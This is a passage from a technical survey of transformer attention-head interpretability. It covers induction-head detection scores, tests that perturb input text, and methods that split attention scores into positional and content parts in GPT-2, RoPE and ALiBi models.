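where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with gap $\ell$. This is 1 if all the gaps are equal and 0.27 for an even mix from 3 to 8. The model learns the general rule if $R$ is below a threshold that shrinks as the number of different trigger tokens grows. The reason is that each gap length strengthens a different link between positions, while all of them strengthen the same content rule. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, though less sharply. These models had a separate vector for each position, and Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts would arise with relative encodings such as RoPE.

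### The standard detection score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and its output makes the attended token more likely to be predicted next. They use random tokens because in ordinary text a head could attend to a plausible next word without having found an earlier copy of the current token.

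Their prefix-matching test takes 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeats them four times after a start token, and averages the attention to the predicted tokens over ten such sequences. For $N$ tokens repeated once, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, average the attention from each token in the second copy, except the last, to the successor of its first occurrence:

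$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} A_{N+t,\,t+1}.$$

The standard score is the mean weight at offset $N - 1$ within the second copy, so it has the fixed-period problem. In practice, a head is unlikely to have learned a preference for exactly the offset set by the researcher's choice of $N$. Running the test with two or three values of $N$ rules out this coincidence and takes little extra compute.

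In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tested language models with 127 million parameters on 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. They counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 0.3, and as a previous-token head if its mean attention to the preceding token was above 0.5. In one model trained on English, an induction head in layer 5 scored 0.70 and a previous-token head in layer 1 scored 0.99.

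They give chance as 1/128, or 0.008, but report about 0.006 for an untrained model. The uniform causal baseline explains most of the difference. Destinations in the second copy can attend to between 129 and 256 sources, so uniform attention gives each source an average weight of $(H_{256} - H_{128})/128$, or 0.0054. Both baselines are far below the threshold, so the choice between them hardly matters here, though it would for a head that scored 0.01.

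The same study is good evidence that training determines which heads become induction heads. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model three times from the same starting weights, changing the token embeddings, the order of the data and the tokenizer. The three sets of induction heads had no heads in common.

One repeated sequence can test for several kinds of head at once. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses 128 sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Attention to the token itself falls at offset 0, to the previous token at offset 1, to the token's earlier copy at offset 100, and to the token after that copy (the induction pattern) at offset 99. The top three heads for attending to earlier copies stood out clearly, but scores for previous-token and induction heads declined gradually, so any cut-off for them is partly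 arbitrary.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Bajaj and colleagues report a mean induction score of 0.54 over all the heads of Mistral-7B. Taken literally, the average head gives more than half its attention weight to one token among more than a thousand, which seems too high. Their ranking of heads looks more reliable. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the probability of the word that followed the earlier copy was 0.0042 after they removed the top-ranked head and 0.0002 after they removed the top 100. By contrast, removing 100 random heads raised that probability in seven of the eight models they tested.

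### What each change to the text tests

The table gives the expected result of each change for two ideal heads.

| Change | What stays the same | Previous-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the tokens | Length and set of tokens | No change | Follows the earlier copy to its new place |
| Use random tokens without repeats | Length | No change | Finds no target |
| Use one token throughout | Length | No change | Matches every earlier position |
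| Shift the whole text | Tokens and offsets | Pattern moves with the text | Pattern moves with the text |
| Swap the earlier copy for another token | Everything else | No change | Loses its target |

**Shuffling** removes phrases and grammar but keeps the tokens, so a head that attends to full stops will still do so. Bajaj and colleagues put 500 common words in random order, repeated the word at index 250 at the end, and measured which word each model predicted next. They averaged over 5,000 shuffles to reduce the effect of related words, such as "blue" and "sky". Most of the instruction-tuned models favoured the word after the earlier copy. But that word was always 249 tokens before the end, so the shuffles averaged out the effects of meaning but not those of position. Varying the position of the repeated word as well would have averaged out both.

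Testing on **random tokens** removes another confound, which is that nearby words in natural text tend to be related, so a head that looks for related words will seem to prefer nearby ones. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) studies models that combine sliding-window attention with layers that have no position encoding, and repeats its analysis on tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. As on natural text, the bias towards recent tokens existed before training and grew stronger with training and depth. This is fairly strong evidence that correlations in the test text didn't cause the bias.

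However, random text can also change the behaviour being studied. In the same paper, the effect of window size became inconclusive for models with RoPE in their sliding-window layers, probably because random tokens altered the decay those models had learned. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) ran the prefix-matching test on a model that handles both text and speech, using random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture. Prefix-matching heads had a similar distribution each time, but their scores varied. A head could therefore pass a fixed threshold for induction heads on one kind of input and fail it on another.

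Small details of the input matter too. Olsson and colleagues found that some heads that did prefix matching on real text got anomalously low scores on the test sequences when there was no start token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) got their random tokens by shuffling real documents, because drawing from the whole vocabulary can pick tokens the model hardly saw in training.

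Feucht and colleagues also show that tests on random tokens can miss word-level heads, which copy a word of several tokens as a unit by attending to its last token. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into three tokens, ordinary induction heads attend to "window" and word-level heads attend to "ane". Random sequences contain few real words, so the standard test includes little that word-level heads would copy. The two groups of heads overlapped little. Disabling the ordinary induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but not from copying English words, and disabling the word-level heads damaged translation. A low score on random tokens is therefore weak evidence that a head ignores content.

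Giving the model a sequence of **identical tokens** is the most direct way to see what position does alone. In the first layer, the resulting map is the head's positional kernel, as *positional kernels of attention heads* explains. The test would also separate two heads that both produce a bright diagonal. The first-layer GPT-2 head that matches identical tokens would lose its diagonal because every position would match equally well, while a head that uses RoPE to attend to the current position would keep it.

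The expected map depends on how the model encodes position. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* shows that with identical tokens, ALiBi produces no sink on the first token, and that with RoPE the sink disappears as the text gets longer, provided the queries and keys are bounded. GPT2-XL, which has learned position vectors, still attended strongly to the first token. Swapping the first position vector with a later one moved the sink to the later position, so in that model the sink depends on the position vector rather than the token.

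Repeating one token many times puts a model into an unusual state beyond the first layer. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) fed Llama-2 a start token and a short prefix, followed by 500 copies of a word such as "cat". An average of many identical vectors is the same as one of them, so the first attention layer produced nearly the same output for the long repetition as for a single token at the start of a text. The neurons that normally mark the first token therefore became active on the repeated ones. A deeper head's map on such a text shows how the head responds to what looks like hundreds of first tokens, which is weak evidence of how its attention depends on position in ordinary text.

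**Shifting the text** separates absolute position from offset and content, but it can't separate those two from each other, because both move with the text. We can either put filler after the start token or leave the text alone and add a constant to its position numbers. Filler gives each token of the text more sources to attend to, so we should drop the filler columns and rescale the rows. Adding a constant should change nothing in a RoPE model, since position enters the scores only through offsets. Oskin shifted whole sequences by up to a million positions and found almost no change in the predicted tokens. For such a model the test mostly checks the code, but in GPT-2, which uses absolute position embeddings, it shows whether a head's attention depends on absolute position.

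To separate offset from content, we have to insert text between the two tokens of interest. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) does this with ambiguous words in small Pythia models. In a sentence such as "He swung the bat", an earlier word settles which kind of bat it is. Candidate heads in Pythia-14M attended from the ambiguous word to this cue. With a string inserted between the two, at least one of two candidate heads in layer 3 still attended to the cue. Several heads in layers 1, 2 and 4 attended instead to the last token of the inserted string, although they had not attended to the cue when it stood directly before the ambiguous word. Unnatural insertions can therefore produce attention patterns that were absent in the original sentences.

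**Swapping one token** changes the content at one position and leaves the rest of the text fixed. In a text with "Marie Curie" and a later "Marie", replacing the first "Marie" with "Pierre" should remove the induction head's target. Replacing "Curie" with "Smith" should leave the attention where it was, because the head selects that position by the token before it. A head that attends to surnames might show the opposite pattern. The causal mask guarantees that attention rows before the swapped token stay the same, which is a useful check.

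A swap can also show how narrow a head's response is. *Start Making Sense(s)* changed the cue's part of speech. In Pythia-14M, almost entirely separate sets of heads attended to verb cues and noun cues, while some heads in the larger Pythia-410M attended to both.

### Aligning texts by role

We can also keep the texts as they are and change how we align them for averaging. Suppose that a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the last word of a sentence's subject. That word is at position 2 in "The war lasted" and at position 3 in "The Black Plague lasted". Averaging by position gives 0.4 at positions 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.4 at each, while averaging by grammatical role gives 0.8 for the subject's last word, with no spread.

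In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) formalise this as a "schema", which divides every prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject and the starting year. They score how much each connection in the model affects the answer, add up the scores within each pair of spans, and average over prompts. The same method works for attention weights, but a sum favours long spans. A head that attends equally to every token gives a two-token subject twice as much weight as a one-token subject, so we should divide by the weight the span would get if attention were spread evenly.

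Pooling all positions in the prompt loses information because positive and negative scores can cancel. When Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small for one task, 17% of the top 1% changed depending on whether scores could cancel across positions, compared with only 4% when the data sample changed. Departures from an average attention map can cancel in the same way, but raw attention weights can't because they are never negative.

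Aligning prompts by role separates position from content only if the layout also varies. If the subject is always the second token, a head that attends to subjects and one that attends to position 2 give the same result however we align the prompts. If the subject's position varies, we can align the prompts and see whether the head's attention follows the subject or stays at position 2.

### A recency preference in an induction head

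*'Recency bias' in an induction head* describes a dependence on position that remains after the position embeddings are removed. The study tested how the induction head in a two-layer, attention-only model behaves when the same token has appeared twice with different successors. Each test sequence had a start token followed by 12 others. Token A appeared early on followed by B, later followed by C, and once more at the end. The other tokens were random. The position of the second A varied from 4 to 10, with 2,000 samples at each position.

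When the second A was at positions 4 to 7, the model gave B and C about the same probability. From position 8 onwards, C became clearly more likely, while B's probability stayed about the same. The induction head's attention to C also grew as C got closer to the end. On sequences of random tokens with no planned repeats, the head's average attention was also higher for more recent tokens, at sequence lengths of both 7 and 48.

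The trend remained after the researcher removed the position embeddings entirely, including in one test where only one of the eight first-layer heads was still active. The most obvious possible causes had been the position embeddings or a first-layer head that passes on position.

The proposed explanation is that most first-layer heads average the value vectors of all the tokens available to them. If $i$ vectors are unrelated, the length of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{i}$, so the output at position 50 is about a fifth as long as at position 2. The length of these averages therefore carries information about position from the causal mask to the second layer. In one first-layer head, each token attends mostly to itself, so the output shrinks much less.

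I don't think shrinking vectors are the full explanation, since they explain why scores change with position but not why recent tokens get higher scores.

If the longer vectors at early positions raised and lowered scores equally often, early tokens would gain attention on average, because the exponential in the softmax adds more weight when a score rises than it removes when a score falls by the same amount. The early vectors must therefore lower this head's scores on average, which the study doesn't test. The recency effect that Kim and colleagues derived from LayerNorm may contribute, since it also begins with first-layer averages and needs no position encoding.

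Random tokens removed the effect of content, and deleting the embeddings removed the explicit position signal, but the head still preferred recent tokens. An induction head may therefore divide its attention unevenly between several earlier copies, as in the four-copy test.

### Finding a head that rarely acts

Induction heads often attend to the first token when the current token hasn't appeared before, as *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* notes. An average over all rows mixes this resting behaviour with the behaviour of interest. If we have a guess about what sets a head off, we can average only over the destinations where that trigger occurs:

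$$\bar A_T = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(m,i)\in T} A^{(m)}_{i,\,s(m,i)}.$$

Here $T$ is the set of destinations with the trigger, across all texts, and $s(m,i)$ is the source that the guess predicts for destination $i$ in text $m$. If the trigger occurs in 5% of rows and the head then puts 0.9 on the predicted source, the conditional average is 0.9. Averaged over all rows, the same attention contributes 0.045, and it is even fainter in an averaged map because the source's position varies.

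The trigger has to come from the text, not from the attention weights. If we picked the rows where the head attended to the predicted source, the average would be high for any head. We also need a comparison, since the predicted sources may be close by, and a head that attends mostly to nearby tokens would then give them high attention too.

Oskin corrects for distance by dividing the attention on each predicted source by the head's mean attention at the same distance, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. In Mistral-7B on ordinary novels, tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token had a ratio of 1.7 over all heads. If the previous token also matched, the ratio was 3.8. For one head in layer 18, the ratios were 21 and 176.

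Pooling attention across heads can easily hide such a head. Over the whole model, the token after the most recent copy received only 1.7% of the non-sink attention, but the layer-18 head gave 51% of its non-sink attention to tokens that followed earlier copies. The ratio doesn't control for which words are involved, and words that follow a repeated word might attract attention anyway. Random tokens avoid this problem, and the results on the novels show that the head also behaves this way on natural text.

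When we can't guess what triggers a head, we can look at the texts in which it attends most strongly. Vig and Belinkov ranked 100,000 Wikipedia sentences by the largest attention weight each produced in a given GPT-2 head. The top sentences for one head in layer 10 contained acronyms, and the head attended from the acronym to the phrase it stood for. A head in layer 11 attended from commas to the place name before them, as in "Marietta, Georgia".

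Top examples can suggest a trigger but are a poor test of it. They don't show how often the trigger occurs without a response, and Vig and Belinkov found that most heads captured several kinds of pattern. Long sentences also tend to rank higher because they contain more pairs of tokens, and so more chances of a high weight.

Quantiles are less extreme than top examples, but they can miss a rare pattern if we compute them separately for each source. The earlier head attends to the sink in 95% of texts and to one of seven other sources in the remaining 5%. Each of those sources gets the weight in only 0.7% of texts, so its 99th percentile is 0 and a map of percentiles would be blank outside the sink. We can instead use the largest weight outside the sink in each row, which is 1 in 5% of texts and so has a 99th percentile of 1. We can then read the rows where this weight is high, guess at a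 trigger, and compute the conditional average on texts we didn't use to make the guess.

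## Splitting the attention score into a positional and a content part

Besides testing a head by changing the text, we can work out how much of its attention score comes from position if we have the model's weights. We have to do this before the softmax. A score is a sum, so it can contain separate positional and content parts, but the softmax makes each weight depend on all the other scores in its row.

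Suppose that the score of source $j$ for destination $i$ is $s_{ij} = p_{ij} + c_{ij}$, where $p_{ij}$ depends only on the two positions. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

$$A_{ij} = \frac{K_{ij}\,C_{ij}}{\sum_{l \le i} K_{il}\,C_{il}}, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{e^{p_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{p_{il}}}, \qquad C_{ij} = e^{c_{ij}}.$$

$K$ is the positional kernel and $C$ is the content factor. Each row of $K$ sums to one and equals the corresponding attention row when all content scores in that row are equal. Adding a constant to every $p_{ij}$ in a row leaves the kernel unchanged. This is convenient because the model does not determine how to divide such a constant between position and content.

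### Why the averaged map is flatter than the kernel

A head's averaged attention map can differ a lot from its positional kernel. For example, suppose the last row of "the cat sat down" has a kernel of 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. Suppose also that every text has exactly one striking token among the four sources, with a content factor of 8 against 1 for the others, and that this token appears at each position equally often, so that content favours no position on average.

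| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking token at source 1 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Striking token at source 2 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Striking token at source 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Striking token at source 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Kernel | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The kernel falls by a factor of 8 from the nearest source to the farthest, but the average falls by a factor of only 4. Because no weight can exceed one, the striking token multiplies the weight of source 4 by less than two, but that of source 1 by more than five. With a much larger content factor, the average would be 0.25 everywhere and match the uniform causal baseline, even though the kernel would be just as steep.

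Averaging the logarithms of the weights, instead of the weights themselves, recovers the kernel in this example. The geometric means of the four columns are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8, which matches the kernel. This works only if the content score has the same mean at every position, and a start token would violate that condition.

### Gibson's decomposition of GPT-2's first layer

GPT-2 adds a position vector $p_i$ to the token vector $e_{x_i}$ before the first layer, so first-layer keys would split neatly into two parts if LayerNorm didn't come first. LayerNorm divides the sum by its length, which depends on both the token and the position. Up to constants that we can fold into the weights, the key at position $i$ is

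$$k_i = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{(e_{x_i} + p_i)\,W_K}{|e_{x_i} + p_i|},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a token vector. For a fixed destination $n$, Gibson approximates this as

$$k_i \approx \underbrace{\sqrt{d}\;\frac{(e_{x_i} + p_n)\,W_K}{|e_{x_i} + p_n|}}_{E_n(x_i)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{d}\;\frac{(p_i - p_n)\,W_K}{\sqrt{|p_i|^2 + C^2}}}_{P_n(i)}.$$

The first term treats the source token as if it were at the destination, so the term depends on the token's identity but not its position. The second term corrects for the token's actual position. Here $C$ is a typical length for a token vector (the midpoint of the range over the vocabulary), so the second term doesn't depend on the token's identity. The square root approximates the length because token vectors and position vectors in GPT-2 are nearly perpendicular.

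Putting $p_n$ in the first term and subtracting it from the second reduces the error for sources close to the destination, which matter most because most first-layer heads give most of their attention to the previous 50 tokens. A typical length is only a rough substitute for the true length, which at a given position varies by about 20% either way depending on the token. But when the source is close to the destination, $p_i - p_n$ is small, so any error in scaling it is also small, and at $i = n$ the approximation is exact.

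Multiplying both parts by the query gives the kernel and the content factor:

$$K_{ni} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_n \cdot P_n(i)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad C_n(x_i) = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_n \cdot E_n(x_i)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The query contains the current token as well as its position, so the kernel could change with the current word. Gibson found that it depends on the word only weakly.

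To test the approximation, Gibson compared the reconstructed attention with the real attention on 100 web texts, using total variation distance, the same measure that underlies the attention variability score. The typical distance was about 0.05, which means the approximation typically puts about 5% of the attention weight in the wrong place. This figure covers only six of the twelve first-layer heads, all with broad kernels. The approximation is accurate enough for readers to trust the overall shape of a kernel, but if a head moves only 5% of its weight in response to content, the error is as large as the effect.

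At position 500, with "the" as the current token, the local kernels concentrate on the nearest tokens, the slowly decaying ones spread over a wide stretch of earlier text, and the uniform ones weight all preceding tokens almost equally. The kernels also tend to keep their shape when the destination moves. GPT-2's learned position vectors don't guarantee this, so smooth kernels that move with the destination are good evidence that the model learned the pattern in training. A similar curve from an ALiBi model would not be good evidence of this.

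### How a head can carry context without responding to it

A head with a broad kernel and weak content dependence gives nearly the same weights in every text, so its variability score would be low. The vectors it takes from each position still differ from text to text. Write $v(x_i)$ for the value vector of the token at position $i$, ignoring the smaller effect of position on values. The head's output is then

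$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_i K_{ni}\,C_n(x_i)\,v(x_i), \qquad D = \sum_i K_{ni}\,C_n(x_i).$$

If $D$ is about the same in every text, each token adds its own fixed contribution, scaled by the kernel. The output is then a running sum that reflects which words have occurred recently and depends little on their order.

The stability of $D$ depends mostly on the kernel's width. If the earlier tokens are independent draws from one distribution, the variance of $D$ is at most $\sum_i K_{ni}^2$ times the variance of the content factor. For a kernel spread evenly over $m$ tokens, this sum is $1/m$. So if the content factor has a standard deviation of half its mean, $D$ varies by about 7% for a kernel covering 50 tokens and by about 35% for one covering two.

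Real tokens are not independent, so Gibson also measured $D$ directly on 1,000 texts. The values clustered around a central value for all six broad heads, but more loosely for three of them. Those three weight common words such as "the" and "of" differently from other words. Computer code, which has few such words, produced outliers.

The approximation lets us calculate what each word in the vocabulary adds to each first-layer neuron, using the weights and the values of $D$ from a single "calibration text". For the neuron that separates British from American spelling, "favour", "BBC" and "Scotland" raise the activation, and "color", "Texas" and "baseball" lower it. This neuron did not activate on the calibration text, so the choice of text can't have produced the finding.

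Gibson then compared the predicted contribution of the six heads with the true one on 1,000 other texts. The median correlation over the selected neurons was 0.95, with 14% of the variance unexplained. For a neuron that responds to religious text, the predictions were consistently too low on the Bible, which has an unusual density of common words. This is still a strong result for heads whose attention maps look nearly blank. A head with low attention variability doesn't choose its sources by content, but its output may still depend on content.

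### Distance curves in RoPE models

RoPE makes the split harder, because it adds no positional term to the score. Treat each pair of coordinates that it rotates as an arrow in a plane, with length $|q_f|$ in the query and $|k_f|$ in the key, and write $\theta_f$ for the rotation per token. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_f |q_f|\,|k_f| \cos(\theta_f \Delta + \phi_f), \qquad \Delta = i - j,$$

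where $\phi_f$ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation. The tokens determine the lengths and $\phi_f$, and the positions determine $\Delta$. Since the two meet inside each cosine, there is no separate positional term to take out. Gibson points out that a RoPE head could prefer one word to another at even positions and reverse that preference at odd ones. A preliminary look at the Pythia models, which use RoPE, did not rule this out.

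An approximate split is still possible if a head's queries all point in roughly the same direction, and its keys do too. We can then replace each by its mean:

$$\hat s(\Delta) = \sum_f |\bar q_f|\,|\bar k_f| \cos(\theta_f \Delta + \bar\phi_f).$$

This sum of cosines depends only on the offset. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and taking the softmax over the available sources gives the head's positional kernel. The kernel can peak nearby, far away or at one particular offset, depending on the mean vectors.

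*TriAttention* (2026) derives this curve and reports that the condition holds widely. It measures concentration as the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. This ratio is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. In Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer open model, it was between 0.977 and 0.980 on mathematics, code and chat, so the mean directions seem to depend on the model rather than on the type of text.

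To test whether the curve predicts real attention, the paper computed the curve for all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B and compared it with the actual scores on a text of about 10,000 tokens. For each query, it correlated predicted and actual scores at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then averaged the correlations over queries. The first head of the first layer had an average correlation of 0.72. The average over all heads was above 0.5 in each of the three models tested.

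These predictions are less accurate for most heads than the paper says. In Qwen3-8B, only 13% of heads had a correlation above 0.7, the level at which the curve accounts for about half the variance. Fewer than 1% were above 0.9, and almost half were at or below 0.5.

Vectors this concentrated can still give only moderate predictions. Even at a ratio of 0.98, a vector can differ from the mean by about a fifth of its length. Also, the slowest pairs barely rotate over thousands of tokens, so a large mean there adds nearly the same amount to every score in a row, which has almost no effect on the softmax. The attention weights depend on the differences between scores, and content may dominate those even when the mean dominates the vectors.

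Correlation also measures the shape of the curve, not its height. A predicted curve with the right shape but half the height would correlate perfectly with the true one, yet it would predict a factor of 10 between weights that actually differ by a factor of 100. A test of the kernel has to compare the weights themselves, as Gibson's does.

Some functional evidence suggests that the curve captures something useful. *TriAttention* uses it to decide which stored keys a model can discard to save memory. With room for 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 42.1% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, against 57.1% with all keys kept. Without the distance term, it solved 18.8%. However, the discarding rule combines the mean query with each key's actual vector, so these results are stronger evidence that queries are stable than that keys are.

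### How a shared mean selects an offset

For a small model, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, worked out which mean vectors make a RoPE head attend at a chosen offset. Their model has one layer and one head, and its task is to copy the token $K$ positions before the end of a random sequence. The construction is Barbero and colleagues' idealised previous-token head with $K$ steps back instead of one: every key contains a shared vector $u$, and every query contains $u$ rotated to match. The mean score is then proportional to

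$$\sum_f w_f \cos\big(\theta_f(\Delta - K)\big),$$

where $w_f$ is the share of $u$'s squared length in pair $f$. At $\Delta = K$ every cosine is 1, so no other offset can score higher.

Singh and colleagues call the shared vector a "carrier". After training on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, the mean key accounted for 82% of the keys' squared length for $K = 2$ and 80% for $K = 3$, and the curve computed from the means peaked at the right offset. In a run they logged throughout, this share rose from 4% to 74% within the first 200 training steps, which shows that training built the positional preference.

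For $K = 1$, the curve from the means peaks at offset 0, the current token, even though the head attends to the previous one. The head avoids attending to the current token by lowering each token's score with itself. The means don't capture this effect because it depends on the query and key coming from the same token. So the mean curve can peak at the wrong offset for previous-token attention, the most common positional pattern.

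The paper also argues that the carrier is necessary, not just sufficient, but it proves only that the means must line up in this way for the curve to reach its greatest possible height at the target. A curve with a lower peak could still be highest at the target, so a head might select an offset with means that are only partly aligned, as the trained means were.

The small model also shows why it helps to look at scores before the softmax. With $K = 2$, the weight on the target fell from 0.83 in sequences of 12 tokens to 0.69 in sequences of 48. The score curve doesn't depend on sequence length, so the weight fell because the softmax divided it among more tokens.

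In a further experiment, the last token specified which of two offsets, 1 or 3, the model should copy from. A single head solved this perfectly. Computing the mean query separately for each instruction gave a curve that peaked at 3 for offset 3 and one that peaked at 0 for offset 1, the same oddity as before for the adjacent token. Averaging over both instructions would have blended two different rules into one curve.

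With two heads, the model was just as accurate, but neither head's mean showed the selection of offset 3, because the selection was split between them. This is one small synthetic task, and in a larger model with two layers of four heads, trained to copy from a fixed offset, one head still had a clear carrier. Still, in large models with dozens of heads per layer, a flat curve for every head doesn't rule out a positional rule that several heads implement together.

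### Models with a separate distance term

In some architectures, the attention score is already partly split. In ALiBi and T5, the kernel of the distance term is the softmax of the biases. Gibson notes that LayerNorm does not complicate this, because the bias is added after it.

The trainable biases in *Attention Needs to Focus* go into a score that also uses RoPE:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} + b_{i-j},$$

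where $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$ and each head has its own $b$. The bias covers distances of up to 512 tokens and is zero beyond that. We can therefore read off the distance term layer by layer without running the model on any text. Between the nearly linear decline of the first layers and the dip and recovery of the upper ones, the middle layers keep the decline at about half the size. The paper suggests that the model relaxes its preference for nearby words as its representations become more abstract.

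These curves show only the part of the positional preference that was learned in $b$. The rotated queries and keys can also contribute a distance curve, which may add to the bias or cancel it. A head in an upper layer can therefore have a flat bias and still be strongly local. Computing the full kernel would require both terms.

When the input was a single repeated word, the same paper found nearly uniform maps with a gradual decay in Llama 2, which uses RoPE, and BLOOM, which uses ALiBi. In a RoPE model, such a map comes from the cosine sum for that word's query and key. Another word could give a different curve, so it makes sense to try several words.

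Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues (2026), in *Parabolic Positional Encoding*, built a vision model whose score separates even more visibly:

$$s_{ij} = a_i \cdot \Delta r_{ij}^2 + b_i \cdot \Delta r_{ij} + q_i \cdot k_j.$$

Here $\Delta r_{ij}$ is the displacement between two image patches along a set of learned directions, and it is squared coordinate by coordinate. The entries of $a_i$ are never positive, so the first term penalises distance. The second term favours patches in a particular direction, such as down and to the right.

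To compare position with content in each head, the researchers exponentiate the two positional terms to get $P_{ij}$ and the content term to get $Y_{ij}$. They average $(P_{ij} - Y_{ij})/\gamma_i$ over the patches that receive most of the attention, where $\gamma_i$ is the sum of $P_{ij}Y_{ij}$ over the row. On photographs, most heads were close to balanced. The clearly positional and clearly content-driven heads were mostly in the first five layers.

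One problem with reading this score as a share of position is that the model computes $a_i$ and $b_i$ from the content of the destination patch. A "positional" head may therefore attend in one direction from a dog's eye and in another from a patch of grass. Its attention would then change with the image, making it content-dependent in the ordinary sense.

The score can also change while the attention weights stay the same. In a row with two sources and all four exponentials equal to 1, the attention weights are both 0.5 and the score is 0. Adding 0.69 to both content scores leaves the weights unchanged, but $Y$ becomes 2, $\gamma$ becomes 4 and the score falls to −0.25. The head now counts as content-driven although its attention is uniform. Normalising $P$ and $Y$ separately within each row, as a positional kernel does, would remove this problem.

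### Splitting the hidden states instead

Gibson's method needs position vectors that the model adds to its tokens, and it stops at the first layer. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, start instead from the hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, and split them with averages. For text $c$ and position $t$, they write

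$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all texts and positions, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the mean over texts at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the mean over positions in text $c$ minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains. The method works at any layer and with any position encoding. The researchers used about 6,400 text samples for each model.

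In GPT-2, the position means trace a smooth curve within about 11 dimensions, while the text means form clusters by topic. The two sets are nearly perpendicular. On the same web texts, the size of the position means relative to the hidden states as a whole was 0.84 in GPT-2, 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2.

If we group the last two terms as $\mathrm{cvec} = \mathrm{ctx} + \mathrm{resid}$ and leave out $\mu$, the score of a source splits into four parts. With $W$ for the product of the query and key matrices, they are:

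| Part | Formula | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Position and position | $\mathrm{pos}_i^\top W\,\mathrm{pos}_j$ | Attend to the previous token |
| Position and content | $\mathrm{pos}_i^\top W\,\mathrm{cvec}_j$ | Attend to full stops, more so late in a text |
| Content and position | $\mathrm{cvec}_i^\top W\,\mathrm{pos}_j$ | After an apostrophe, attend to early positions |
| Content and content | $\mathrm{cvec}_i^\top W\,\mathrm{cvec}_j$ | Attend to copies of the current token |

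Gibson's split divides the key but not the query, so it puts the first and third parts in the kernel and the other two in the content factor. This is why a "positional" kernel can still vary with the current word. Song and Zhong's version keeps the mixed parts separate.

This split was applied to three GPT-2 heads from the induction mechanism. The position–position part dominated in the head that attends to neighbouring tokens, while the content–content part dominated in the head that attends to copies of the current token and in the induction head, which attends to the tokens after those copies. The induction head therefore matched tokens instead of relying on a memorised distance. Without the split, telling these two apart requires repeated sequences with different periods.

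Song and Zhong also propose a reason why local attention is so common. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position–position score was highest at the destination itself for over 80% of positions. Because the position means change smoothly, sources close to that peak must also score highly, so attention extends to neighbouring positions. Their models trained on language had this smoothness, but a small model trained on addition did not. This suggests that the smoothness comes from the training data, although the addition model differed in other ways too.

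A position mean also includes whatever content is typical of that position, such as titles at the start of documents. In a test on random tokens, BLOOM still produced similar low-dimensional, smooth position means, so typical content can't be the main explanation for this structure.

### Where the split fails

LayerNorm mixes the parts again at every layer. A head computes its queries and keys from the normalised hidden states, so all four parts of a score share a factor that depends on the lengths of both vectors. Each length depends on position and content together, so the positional factor is no longer the same for every text. With the 20% variation in Gibson's first-layer lengths, a positional contribution of 3 to a score would range from 2.5 to 3.75 depending on the source token, and the softmax would turn that range into a factor of 3.5 between weights.

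Later layers pose a more basic problem because they can get positional information from outside the position encoding. BLOOM and Llama 2 never add position vectors to their hidden states, yet Song and Zhong found position-dependent means in the hidden states of both. The likely source is the causal mask, as in the two-layer induction model that kept its recency preference without position embeddings.

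This matters for a learned pattern in GPT-2. Its previous-token heads, including head 11 of layer 4, still attend to the previous token when the model receives averaged position embeddings, which no longer separate a token from its neighbour. If the average covers all positions, $p_i - p_n$ is zero for every source, so $P_n(i)$ vanishes and every first-layer kernel is exactly uniform. A method that took position only from the embeddings would therefore predict no previous-token heads.

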